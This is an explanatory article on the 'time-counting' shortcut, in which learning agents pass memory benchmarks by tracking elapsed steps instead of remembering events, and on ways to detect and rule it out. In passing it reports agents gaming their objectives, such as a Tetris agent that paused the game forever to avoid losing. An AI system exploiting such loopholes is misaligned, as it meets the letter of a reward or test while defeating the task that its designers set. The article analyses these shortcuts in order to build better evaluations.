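# Counting time instead of remembering: a shortcut in memory tasks for learning agents, and how to rule it out

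## What does it mean to solve a memory task by counting time?

In a memory task, the right action depends on something the agent can no longer observe. For example, a simulated robot arm might be told to pick up a cube and place it on a target three times, then press a button. The scene looks much the same after the second placement as after the third, with the cube on the target and the gripper empty. The robot cannot tell from the camera image alone whether to reach for the cube again or for the button, so it needs some record of the past. The obvious record is a count of its picks. But if every pick takes about the same time, the robot can also succeed by pressing the button once the usual amount of time has passed.

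An agent that takes the time-counting shortcut uses elapsed time, meaning the number of steps since the episode or some event in it began, in place of the stored information that the task was meant to test. A robot that counts picks and one that counts time get the same score as long as the work goes at its usual pace. Their scores differ if the arm stands still for a while, because elapsed time increases without any new picks.

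### Agents, policies and the past

At each step, an agent receives an observation of its environment, such as a camera image, and takes an action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action from the available information.

There are two common ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward as it acts, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. In imitation learning, a person or a script demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Researchers developed most of the classic memory tasks for reinforcement learning, but most of the direct causal evidence that trained policies use elapsed time comes from robot policies trained by imitation. These policies learn from demonstrations at whatever pace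 the demonstrator kept.

A task needs no memory if the current observation oₜ always determines the best action. A policy of the form π(aₜ | oₜ) is then enough, where aₜ is the action at step t. Memory tasks are partially observable, meaning that the current observation alone does not determine the best action. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation, in which the policy depends on the whole history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ). Working with the full history is usually impractical, so agents learn to compress it into a memory state mₜ and act on that.

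Counting time is a very crude way to compress the past, keeping only the step number t. A time-only policy, π(aₜ | oₜ, t), uses only the current observation and the step number to choose an action. Strictly speaking, an agent that keeps this count itself does have a memory, since camera images don't show the step number, but it has no memory of what happened.

### The T-maze and the repetition-counting task

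The T-maze is a corridor with a junction at the end and a cue at the start that determines the correct turn. AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a version with a coloured cue, where red means the reward is at the top of the junction and green means it is at the bottom. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025), which credits the task to Bakker (2001), gives a typical set-up. The environment picks one of two hallways with equal probability and shows the agent which one it is in only in the first cell. After that, the agent observes only whether it is in the hallway or at the junction. A correct turn earns +4 and a wrong one −0.1.

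The delay is the number of steps between the end of the cue and the decision. A fixed delay is the same in every episode, whereas the environment draws a variable delay at random each time. Shchendrigin and colleagues used both in a maze that chains many corridors together, with a fresh cue at the start of each. Either all corridors had the same length, or each length came from a uniform distribution between one and a maximum. Designers sometimes vary the delay for reasons unrelated to counting time. In *Explain My Surprise* (2022), a maze with a nominal length of 100 was actually 100 to 109 steps long, so that agents training in parallel copies of the environment would not all see the same thing at the same moment.

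The cube task from the opening is called PickXtimes. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as one of 16 simulated manipulation tasks for testing memory in vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are robot controllers that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. The instruction gives a colour and a number of repetitions. The robot picks up and places the cube of that colour the required number of times and then presses the button, which takes 538 steps on average. The policies in *RoboMME* learn by imitation from 100 demonstrations per task, which a script generates by replaying planned waypoints. A prompt for this task in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?* (2026) states the intended solution. One repetition is a completed pick followed by a placement on the target, and the model is to count only confirmed history, "never frames".

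Dai and colleagues built all 16 tasks so that identical observations can follow different histories and require different actions. PickXtimes meets this condition only when the instruction asks for two or more repetitions. Zhang and An (2026) point out in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* that when it asks for only one, the first natural moment to press the button is already the right one. This applies to 16 of the benchmark's 50 test episodes for the task. In Zhang and An's tests, a policy with no memory succeeded in 18 of the 50, so a score of around a third on PickXtimes is poor evidence of memory for either events or time.

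### Which action, when, and how much

Tasks differ in what an agent must remember. It may be which action to take, when to take it, or how much of the job is already done. How useful a clock is depends heavily on which of these the task requires. (Dai and colleagues use a different division, into when, where, what and how, and their "when" covers both timing and counting.)

In the usual T-maze, the agent needs memory only to decide which action to take. According to *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), if the cue is one of R equally likely possibilities, the agent must carry log₂ R bits through every step of the corridor and none after it has turned. With two cues, that is one bit. Counting time cannot supply this bit, because the agent reaches the junction at the same step, say step 10, whether the cue was red or green. A policy that uses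 only time therefore turns correctly in half of episodes, however long it trains. With rewards of +4 for a correct turn and −0.1 for a wrong one, it would average 1.95 per episode, against 4 for an agent that stored the cue.

This relies on the environment drawing the cue independently of anything a clock can measure, a condition that can fail unnoticed. In an exploratory study on MIKASA-Robo, another robot benchmark, Zhang and An found a policy that appeared to infer how many times a light had blinked from how long the blinking lasted, since the duration varied with the number of blinks.

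In most T-mazes, the agent doesn't need to work out when to turn, because the observation shows the junction. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) uses a variant with a flag that goes up one step before the junction, so again the agent only has to remember the direction. If a designer removed every such marker, so that all cells looked alike and a turn worked only at the correct one, counting steps would help with timing. The agent could find the exact moment to turn if the delay were fixed, but could only narrow it to a range if the delay varied. In either case, it would still have to get the direction from the cue.

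Some tasks are meant to test timing. In StopCube, another RoboMME task, the robot must press a button exactly when a moving cube makes a specified visit to a target, such as its third. In 98 of 100 demonstrations, the arm hovers motionless above the button for a median of 198 steps before pressing it. Zhang and An treat elapsed time as legitimate information there, which seems right, because using a clock is a shortcut only if the task was supposed to test something else.

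In PickXtimes, the policy must keep track of how many repetitions it has completed, and because the pace is steady, elapsed time predicts this surprisingly well. In undisturbed episodes, the median step at which the policy pressed the button was 279 for one repetition, 424 for two, 579 for three, 729 for four and 852 for five, or roughly 140 more steps for each additional repetition. Zhang and An also tried to predict the number of completed repetitions at each step of a demonstration, using only the step number. The prediction was right 89% of the time, against 47% for always guessing the most common count. On SwingXtimes, a similar task in which the robot carries a cube back and forth between two targets, the figures were 80% and 42%.

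Those percentages are per-step accuracies, not directly task success rates. A time-only policy might do better at the task than they imply, because it also receives the current image. It can wait until the cube is back on the target and only then use the clock. Repetitions are about 140 steps apart, so the policy could still identify the right placement if its clock were off by less than half that, or about 70 steps.

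### Why this counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. A standard benchmark draws its test cases from the same distribution as the training data, so a rule that relies on a regularity in the training data also works on the test. The rule fails when someone removes that regularity without changing the real task.

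Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy drops to chance when the shapes appear in different places, because it had learned to classify by location and ignore shape. They add that there was no way to tell from the training data which of the two rules the network's designers wanted, since both fit.

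PickXtimes has the same structure, with the number of picks in the role of shape and elapsed time in the role of location. At a steady pace the two rise together, and imitation learning gives credit for any feature that predicts the demonstrator's next action. The incidental regularity is the pace. (Reinforcement learning has shortcuts of its own. Geirhos and colleagues cite an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely so as never to lose.)

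The problem also occurs in animal experiments. Geirhos and colleagues describe one in which rats ran a maze, apparently by distinguishing subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats have crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. Until then, the results had looked like good data on colour vision. Time counting matters mainly because it can mislead researchers in the same way, when they read a high score on a memory task as evidence of a memory that the agent may not have. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) complain that claims about agents' memory are "vague and often misleading", partly because some tasks leave room for shortcuts. A high score does not show whether an agent is remembering or counting time, since either could produce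 it.

The mistake can also matter in practice, because real robots have to wait when a planner is slow, an operator pauses them or a safety check has to clear. When Zhang and An inserted two five-second pauses into PickXtimes, the strongest policy released with RoboMME fell from 47 successes in 50 episodes to 16, nearly always because it pressed the button too early. The pauses were scripted and the test was run in simulation, so the result doesn't show how often such failures would occur in actual use.

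### Two relatives of time counting

An agent can also pass a memory task by storing the cue in its own position. In a wide enough corridor, an agent could keep to the left wall after seeing red and to the right wall after seeing green, so that its current observation at the junction contains the answer. Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks*, ruled this out in their T-maze by moving the player, after the cue, to a "limbo" where it could not move until the delay was over. *Explain My Surprise* reports a similar shortcut in a 3D game where the agent is supposed to remember a column's colour. An agent without memory learned to keep the column in sight. In both cases the information about the cue survives outside the agent's memory, whereas a clock contains no information about the cue.

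The other related case is a memory that works but covers only a short period. Many agents can directly process only a limited number of recent steps, called their context length (K). If an agent's memory is a sliding window of this kind, the window must be at least as long as the corridor, according to AIhub. An agent with a 50-step window will pass a 20-step T-maze by using the cue, as intended, but it will fail a 100-step one because the cue will have dropped out of the window.

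Different changes to a task expose these three habits. Drawing the delay at random between 10 and 20 steps stops an agent from relying on a step count to know when to turn, but it doesn't affect the wall-hugging agent or the one with a 50-step window. A 100-step corridor is too long for the window, but position storing still works, and so does counting steps if the delay is fixed. Immobilising the agent prevents position storing, but the agent can still count steps.

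## How does an agent keep track of elapsed time?

An agent needs the step number, or something that changes regularly with it, to use the time-counting shortcut. Some environments include the step number in the observation, and some network architectures attach it to everything the agent stores. An agent that gets neither can still track time through the activity of a recurrent network or through its own movements. An agent without a memory module may therefore still be able to track time, which makes it a less reliable baseline than it seems.

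### Timers in the observation

The plainest example is "memory length", a stylised T-maze in bsuite, which is a collection of small diagnostic experiments for reinforcement-learning agents. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, define an episode of N steps in which the observation at step t is

oₜ = (cₜ, t/N).

The first number is the cue. It is −1 or +1 with equal probability at step 1, and 0 from then on. The agent earns a reward only if its last action matches the cue. The second number is a clock that gives the fraction of the episode that has passed, so it reaches 1 when the agent has to decide, whatever the length of the maze. In a 20-step maze, it is 0.05 at the first step and 0.5 halfway.

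As in other T-mazes, a clock alone doesn't help an agent choose the right action, and the bsuite results support this. Two of the agents, DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, have no recurrent network and act only on the current observation. That observation includes t/N, so they are in effect time-only policies. Osband and colleagues found that neither learned anything at lengths above 1, whereas a recurrent agent performed well up to 30 steps.

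A timer is more of a problem when the quantity to remember grows with time. In CountRecall, a task from the POPGym library of partially observable environments, the agent receives a card at each step and has to say how many cards of a specified kind it has seen so far. *POPGym* (2023) describes two inputs per turn, the next card and the card to be counted. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which uses CountRecall to evaluate a new memory architecture, also lists a timer. Anyone who runs the task should therefore check whether the observations in their version include one.

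The timer helps an agent here. Wang and colleagues deal 104 cards from four categories. Suppose there are 26 of each, as with the suits in two ordinary packs. After t cards, the expected count for any category is t/4. Halfway through the deck that is 13, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so an agent that always answered 13 would be exactly right about 18% of the time. A random guess between 0 and 26 would be right less than 4% of the time. POPGym has a setting that gives partial credit for near misses. According to its documentation, a poor agent and a perfect one get the same total reward if the tolerance is large enough. The default is strict, but a looser setting would give much more reward for an estimate from the clock.

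Two of the other tasks in the same evaluation also show the agent a clock. In one, Dark Key-to-Door, the agent searches a dark room for a key and then a door, with at most 50 actions per attempt. Zhang and An point out that elapsed time is legitimately part of the state when there is a time limit, since an agent with three actions left may need to behave differently from one with forty.

### Position codes that double as clocks

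Many agents use a transformer, a network that weighs each item in a stored list by its relevance to the current decision. This weighing does not depend on the items' order, so designers usually add a code for each item's position. A common choice is the sinusoidal encoding, which represents step t by pairs of values sin(ωᵢt) and cos(ωᵢt) for a range of frequencies ωᵢ. Like the hands of a clock, these pairs cycle at different speeds. The fast ones distinguish one step from the next, and the slow ones distinguish early in the episode from late. If the numbering starts at the beginning of the episode, the newest item's code gives the current step number, and a policy can use it to tell the time while ignoring everything else in memory.

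One of POPGym's baseline agents, the positional MLP, receives the step number but has no memory. It is a feedforward network, so it computes each action from its current input alone. It applies a sinusoidal encoding to the step number and adds the result to its other features. According to *POPGym*, this allows the agent to learn a policy that changes over the episode without explicitly using memory. The agent therefore implements the time-only policy π(aₜ | oₜ, t). The library also has a plain MLP that doesn't receive the step number, so the difference between the two agents' scores on a task gives a rough idea of how much knowing the time helps.

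How much a position code reveals about elapsed time depends on where the numbering starts. Wang and colleagues compared a sliding-window transformer, which attends only to the last 40 records, to their own design, which processes the history in segments of 32 steps. Records in the sliding window keep their absolute position in the task, so at step 400 the agent has lost its first 360 records but still has the number 400. In the segmented design, the numbering restarts with each segment, so the position code shows only how far the agent is into the current one. To keep a longer count, the agent would have to store it in the summary it carries from one segment to the next.

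With absolute numbering, a long enough run also takes the agent past any number it saw in training. Wang and colleagues trained both agents on 500-step Key-to-Door tasks and then let them run for 4,000 steps. The sliding-window agent completed 24.1 doors per task at the training length, but only 4.9 in the last 500 steps of the long run. The segmented agent went from 29.1 to 46.0. The two agents also differ in what they retain, so this isn't clean evidence about the position codes. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues warn against reading it as a clean test of their summary.

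Robot policies can also have this kind of clock. The strongest policy that Zhang and An tested stores 32 past frames, each with a sinusoidal encoding of its absolute time step.

### Counting in a recurrent network

A recurrent network has no list of stored items. It processes one observation at a time and updates an internal state, which it carries to the next step. A single unit c of that state is enough to time a ten-step delay:

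```
when the cue disappears:   c = 0
at every later step:       c = c + 1
action:                    turn if c ≥ 10, otherwise go forward
```

After the cue disappears, the unit needs no input to keep counting, so it would count just as well in a corridor where every cell looked the same.

Whether a real network can do this depends on its update rule. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has memory cells that follow

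cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·c̃ₜ,

where the forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate value c̃ₜ lies between −1 and 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, show how this works as a counter. With both gates at 1, the cell keeps its old value and adds the candidate, so it counts up or down by one. With fₜ = 1 and iₜ = 0 it holds its value, and with both at 0 it resets. All of these settings are at the ends of the gates' range, which makes them relatively easy for training to reach and keep.

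Triggering an action at a threshold is a little harder than the three lines above suggest. An LSTM usually reads out its cells through the tanh function, which is almost flat for large inputs, so a count of 9 and a count of 10 look practically identical. What it can easily distinguish is a positive value from a negative one. A network can therefore count towards zero, for example by setting the cell to −1 at the cue and adding 0.1 at each step, so that it reaches zero after ten. (Peephole connections, which Weiss and colleagues credit to Gers and Schmidhuber (2000), get around the problem by exposing the cell's value without the flattening.)

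The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a popular and simpler alternative to the LSTM. Its update is

hₜ = zₜ·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)·h̃ₜ,

where zₜ is between 0 and 1 and h̃ₜ is between −1 and 1. The two weights always add up to one, so the network can't keep the whole of the old value and also add something to it. The new state is an average of the old value and the candidate, and it never leaves the range from −1 to 1. A plain recurrent network with a tanh update has the same limit. Weiss and colleagues conclude that these networks can learn to count up to some bound that they saw in training, but won't generalise far beyond it.

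One experiment tested counting on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, meaning some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network can recognise these by counting up through the a's and back down through the b's. Small LSTMs and GRUs, with 10 units each, were trained on strings with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256, then began to miscount by one. The GRU made the same error from n = 39, well inside its training range. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87.0% of the time. A plot of the LSTM's activity clearly showed particular units counting, while the GRU had no clear counters. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also found the GRU to be the weaker counter. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes LSTM-based models as provably more expressive than simple recurrent ones, and GRU-based models as in some ways no more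 powerful than simple ones.

An agent with a GRU could still count time despite these results. The experiments tested string recognition, where the network has to handle many different counts and a single miscount gives the wrong answer. A fixed delay requires only one count, which is the same in every training episode. A GRU could track it by shrinking a value instead of adding to it. If a unit is set to 1 at the cue and loses a tenth of its value at each step, it is at 0.39 after nine steps and 0.35 after ten, so a threshold of 0.37 would separate the two. This method is adequate for a short corridor but gets worse for longer delays, because the differences between neighbouring steps also shrink.

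### Agents that learned to time an interval

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) examined whether reinforcement learning actually produces such counters. They adapted a task that neuroscientists use with humans and other primates. Like StopCube, the task is specifically about timing, and the experiment shows which clocks training can find.

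The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by shifting its gaze. It first looks at a cross in the centre, and a target appears elsewhere on the screen. A red "Ready" cue flashes, and a yellow "Set" cue follows after a sample interval. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze onto the target. For each trial, the environment picks the sample interval at random from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. The agent earns a reward if its own interval is close enough to the sample, and the tolerance tightens as it succeeds.

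Deverett and colleagues compared two agents that had the same kind of visual network and differed only in the layer after it. One used an LSTM with 128 units and the other a feedforward layer of the same size. The recurrent agent reproduced the intervals almost perfectly. It also handled intervals it had not trained on, both between and beyond the training values, so it had learned a general rule rather than memorizing ten durations.

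The LSTM agent's method was close to the one for recognising aⁿbⁿ. Deverett and colleagues summarised the activity of the LSTM's cells by its first principal component, the single direction along which it varied most. This component rose steadily from the Ready cue until the Set cue, then fell, returning to its initial value after the same amount of time. The agent's gaze stayed near the centre of the screen during the sample interval, so it was tracking time through the network's internal activity.

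The feedforward agent learned the task even though it carries no information from one frame to the next, but it learned more slowly and performed less accurately. Its intervals were more variable, it tended to overshoot the shortest samples and undershoot the longest, and it generalised less well to new intervals. These are all familiar features of human and animal timing, and a standard psychophysical model of human performance fitted the agent's behaviour fairly well.

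The agent kept track of time through its eye movements. After the Ready cue, its gaze moved along a stereotyped path across the screen. When the Set cue appeared, its gaze switched to another path, which ended at the target. The distance its gaze had travelled by then depended on the length of the sample interval and determined where the second path began. At any moment, the agent could work out the elapsed time from where it was looking, which was part of its current observation. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the biological term for coordinating through traces left in the environment. They compare it to an experiment in which rats learned to time an interval by filling it with a fixed routine of movements.

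The previous section described agents that could store a cue by staying close to one wall of a corridor. The feedforward agent similarly used its position to keep track of time. This complicates a common check on memory tasks, which is to run an agent without memory and see whether it fails. If that agent can move freely during the delay, it may still be able to track time, so its score won't necessarily show how well it could do from the current observation without timing information.

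Other variations suggest that recurrent agents can easily keep track of time. Agents with a GRU, a plain recurrent network or a more elaborate memory module all learned the task, though the last two showed some biases. Even an agent whose LSTM had random parameters that stayed fixed during training did as well as the ordinary LSTM agent. This is probably because the state of a random recurrent network already changes from step to step in a repeatable way, so the rest of the agent only has to learn which state corresponds to which moment.

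The two kinds of clock responded differently to a change in the learning algorithm. Normally the algorithm used stretches of 100 steps to assign credit for a reward to earlier actions. When Deverett and colleagues cut these into chunks of 10 steps, the feedforward agent got much worse but the recurrent one did not. The feedforward agent could build its clock only by learning a long sequence of movements, so it depended on the algorithm to connect a reward with movements made much earlier.

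The agents failed on variants in which the target appeared at a random place on the screen. They also failed when the task required them to hold their gaze still, probably because random exploration almost never keeps the gaze in one place long enough to earn a first reward. Unfortunately, this requirement would have been the obvious way to stop the feedforward agent from tracking time by moving its gaze. Since the recurrent agent failed too, the result is more informative about exploration than about timing.

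### Time codes that the behaviour does not need

Neurons in the hippocampus called time cells fire one after another during a delay, each at its own moment. Other neurons ramp steadily up or down. Their activity therefore indicates how much time has passed. Both patterns also appear in artificial agents, and a simulated version of a touchscreen memory test for rodents shows why they are easy to over-interpret.

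In this test, a signal appears at the left or right corner of a small arena, and the agent has to touch it. All signals then disappear for 40 steps. After the delay, the agent touches a start signal, both corners light up, and it earns a reward for choosing the corner that was not lit before. An agent with a 512-unit LSTM learned the task well through reinforcement learning, but one without the LSTM did not.

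Of the 512 units, 328 varied during the delay. Of these, 86 rose or fell steadily, and the other 242 peaked at different points, together covering the delay like time cells. The exact split doesn't mean very much, because the threshold for counting a unit as varying was tiny and the second group included every varying unit that wasn't a steady ramp. Decoders, which are simple classifiers trained on the units' activity, provide better evidence. They could recover how much of the delay had passed from a single moment of activity in either group.

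Yet the agent had no obvious need to track elapsed time. The start signal reappeared when the delay was over, so the agent didn't have to work out when to act, and elapsed time had no bearing on which corner was correct. The experimenters then made memory unnecessary as well, by rewarding the agent for choosing either corner. Agents trained on this version chose each corner about half the time, but units that peaked in sequence still appeared. When the task required memory, the lit corner could be decoded from these units until the end of the delay, whereas when it didn't, decoding accuracy gradually fell to chance.

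The ramping units didn't follow this pattern. Throughout the delay, a decoder could still identify from their activity which corner had been lit, even when the agent had no use for that information. So a decoder can find both cue and time information that the agent doesn't need.

In another version of the task, the delay was 20, 40 or 60 steps, chosen at random. The agents learned just as quickly, and their units' activity still followed absolute time. Short delays cut off the usual sequence of activity, while in long delays the units sustained their activity through the extra steps. Decoders could still recover the elapsed time accurately, so varying the delay doesn't stop the agent from keeping track of time.

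These results are not very surprising given the agent with the random LSTM. If a recurrent state changes over a delay without repeating itself, a decoder can in principle learn to read the time from it, whatever the network uses that state for. The agent in the rodent test could also move during the delay and see its own position in its input image, so some of the decodable time may have come from a habitual route rather than an internal counter. Finding a time code in an agent shows that the time-counting shortcut is available to it, but not that its behaviour relies on the code.

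Wang and colleagues make the same distinction about their own agent. A linear decoder could recover the hidden key's location in Key-to-Door from the agent's summary of the past, but they note that this shows only that the information is present. To test whether the agent used it, they replaced its summary with one from a different room. On its next attempt, the agent went to the key's location in that other room far more often than it did with its own summary.

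## When is elapsed time enough, and why would training settle on it?

A clock helps an agent pass a memory task only if elapsed time helps predict the right action. The task determines how much the clock can help, and for simple tasks this can be worked out with a little arithmetic. Whether training leads an agent to rely on the clock is a separate question, and the evidence on that is much better for imitation learning than for reinforcement learning.

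### Three best achievable returns

An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average return is simply the success rate. For any given task, consider the best average return that each of these kinds of policy could achieve:

- J(o), for policies π(a | o) that see only the current observation
- J(o, t), for time-only policies π(a | o, t), which also see the step number
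- J(h), for policies π(a | h) that see the whole history

Extra information can't lower the best achievable return, because a policy can ignore it, so J(o) ≤ J(o, t) ≤ J(h). The difference J(o, t) − J(o) is what a clock adds, and J(h) − J(o, t) is what a memory of events adds beyond the clock. If the second difference is zero, even a perfect score is no evidence that the agent remembers events.

This working definition for judging memory tasks is not a standard metric, but the kinds of policy are standard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls them stationary, time-dependent and history-dependent. It also points out that time-dependent and history-dependent policies are equivalent if the agent can't observe anything, since the history then contains no events for it to react to.

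When the agent does observe something, policies that use only the current observation and the time step can still do surprisingly well. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) computed the best policies of this kind. On 60% of its test instances, they came within 20% of the best history-dependent policy, though on other problems the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) looks for such policies because they are simple to implement and behave predictably.

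Exact values usually can't be computed for large tasks. *My Brain is Full* (2013) notes that even finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on all problems as they grow. Researchers therefore have to train agents of each kind and compare their scores. Each score is a lower bound on the best return that kind of agent can achieve, so the difference between two scores can be too large or too small.

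### Counting at a known and an unknown pace

In a simplified version of PickXtimes, with numbers made up for illustration, the robot picks and places the cube repeatedly, and the policy only decides when to press the button. It succeeds if it presses when exactly three repetitions are complete. We assume for now that the camera image always looks the same, so it shows neither how many repetitions are complete nor how far the robot is through the current one.

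If every repetition takes 50 steps, exactly three are complete from step 150 to step 199. A time-only policy that presses at step 150 is always right, so J(o, t) and J(h) are both 100%, and remembering the picks adds nothing. Without a clock, the policy can do no better than press with a fixed probability at each step. If x is its chance of getting through 50 steps without pressing, it succeeds with probability x³(1 − x), which is at most 10.5%.

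Now suppose the pace is 30, 50 or 75 steps per repetition, with equal probability, and stays the same throughout the episode. Exactly three repetitions are complete during steps 90–119 at the fastest pace, 150–199 at the middle one and 225–299 at the slowest. These windows don't overlap. The image reveals nothing about the pace, so a time-only policy can't adjust when it presses to match, and any moment it chooses is right for at most one pace. It therefore succeeds in at most a third of episodes, even if it chooses the moment at random. A policy that counts picks still succeeds every time.

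The limit of one third relies heavily on the image being uninformative. Suppose the camera shows how far the robot is through the current repetition. At step 90, only a robot on the 30-step pace has just put the cube down, so the policy can press if it sees that. At step 175, a robot on the 50-step pace is halfway through a repetition, while one on the 75-step pace is a third of the way through. The policy can press in the first case and otherwise wait until step 225. It is then right every time without remembering any picks, because it can work out the pace from the image and the clock. Real camera images show the arm, so a pace that varies only between episodes may be less of an obstacle to time counting than it appears.

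### Storing a cue in the arrival time

In the T-maze, an agent can't tell the cue from a clock if it reaches the junction at the same step after either cue. But an agent that can stand still can make its arrival time depend on the cue. For example, it could wait d steps in the start cell after a red cue and set off immediately after a green one, then use the step number at the junction to tell which cue it saw.

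This works only if the environment lets the agent wait and the agent can see when it has reached the junction. The cue disappears after one step, so an agent that waits longer must also be able to recognise the start cell. It can then follow the rule "if still in the start cell before step d + 1, keep waiting". An agent that saw green has already left, so the rule affects only agents that saw red.

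If the corridor always has the same length, waiting one step after one of the cues is enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose the walk to the junction instead takes between 11 and 20 steps, with all ten lengths equally likely, and the agent waits three steps after red. It then arrives at steps 11–20 if the cue was green and at steps 14–23 if it was red. Arrivals at steps 11–13 must mean green and arrivals at steps 21–23 must mean red, and together these make up 30% of episodes. In the other 70%, both cues are equally likely and the agent has to guess. Its accuracy is 0.30 + 0.35 = 65%.

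Waiting d steps gives an accuracy of 0.5 + d/20, for waits of up to ten steps. A one-step wait gives 55%, barely better than guessing, but a ten-step wait gives 100%. Varying the delay therefore doesn't stop this strategy from working if the agent can wait for longer than the range over which the delay varies.

The table gives the best success rates for both examples under these assumptions. They are calculations, not experimental results.

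| Task | J(o) | J(o, t) | J(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repetitions, always 50 steps each | 10.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Three repetitions, pace of 30, 50 or 75 steps, uninformative image | about 10% | 33% | 100% |
| T-maze, no waiting | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| T-maze, fixed length, waiting allowed | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| T-maze, ten lengths, wait of at most one step | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| T-maze, ten lengths, wait of ten steps allowed | 50% | 100% | 100% |

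A small penalty for each step may not discourage waiting. In the T-maze of Stepleton and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.001 for every step. Waiting ten steps loses only 0.01, while always choosing correctly earns 1 more on average than guessing. The maze's "limbo" stops the agent from storing the cue in its position, but the agent chooses when to enter the teleporter that leads there. If the time in limbo is fixed, an agent with a clock could in principle enter earlier after one cue than after the other. Stepleton and colleagues don't report any agent that exploited this weakness in the task.

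### Why imitation learning would favour the clock

Extra information can't lower the best achievable return, but it can lower the return an agent reaches after training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

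That example is illustrative, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They trained policies to play Pong from demonstrations and printed a symbol for the previous action on each image. Policies that saw the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies that didn't, but played worse. They also cite earlier results from simulated driving, where a policy that saw the car's past positions fitted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't. When driving, it covered 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other policy, and had about twice as many collisions.

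*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many of these failures to policies that copy the demonstrator's previous action. For example, suppose a demonstrator waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action gets every step of this demonstration right except one. When it drives the car itself, it never sets off, because its own last action was always to brake. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from what it observes.

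They tested this on six simulated control tasks by training a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. On the humanoid task, the mean squared error was 0.018 for the imitator and 0.693 for the demonstrator. Some imitators of a running "half-cheetah" never started moving.

Elapsed time meets similar conditions in a task like PickXtimes. The demonstrator's actions depend on progress, which is closely related to elapsed time when the pace is steady, and a time-stamped memory makes the time very easy to read. Zhang and An describe elapsed time as a special case of the problem. They add that the demonstrations contain almost no idle stretches, so training never penalises a policy for inferring progress from elapsed time.

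A policy that relies on elapsed time is harder to detect than a copycat policy, which copies the previous action. A copycat policy usually fails as soon as it takes control, because the previous action is now its own instead of the demonstrator's. Elapsed time still predicts progress as long as the robot keeps to about the demonstrator's pace, so ordinary test episodes may not reveal that a policy depends on it.

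Training the policy to report the correct count may not solve this. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a task where a robot enters a seven-digit password by pressing buttons. They trained the image-processing part of the policy to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed so far. This extra training improved the predictions on new demonstrations, but when the policy controlled the robot, it reduced the accuracy of the count from 86% to 18% and task success from about 56% to 19%.

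Mark and colleagues blame limited coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and the demonstrations contain only a small fraction of them, mostly from people doing the task well. Many features can then predict the correct count on the demonstrations, and nothing in training favours the ones that still work when the robot makes a mistake. The experiment didn't show which features the policy used, so it isn't direct evidence of time counting. But it suggests that labelling the right answer won't prevent time counting if the clock also predicts that answer throughout the training data.

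Some training choices reduce the problem. Robot policies often predict a sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. Mark and colleagues found that when the policy predicted 10 actions at a time, the error in reading the password count from its internal features was 7.2 times as large in its own episodes as in demonstrations. When it predicted 50, the error was only 2.9 times as large. Longer chunks probably make features that predict only the next action less useful. But counting time can predict actions many steps ahead if the pace is steady, so it isn't clear that longer chunks would discourage it.

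### Why a remembered cue is harder to learn

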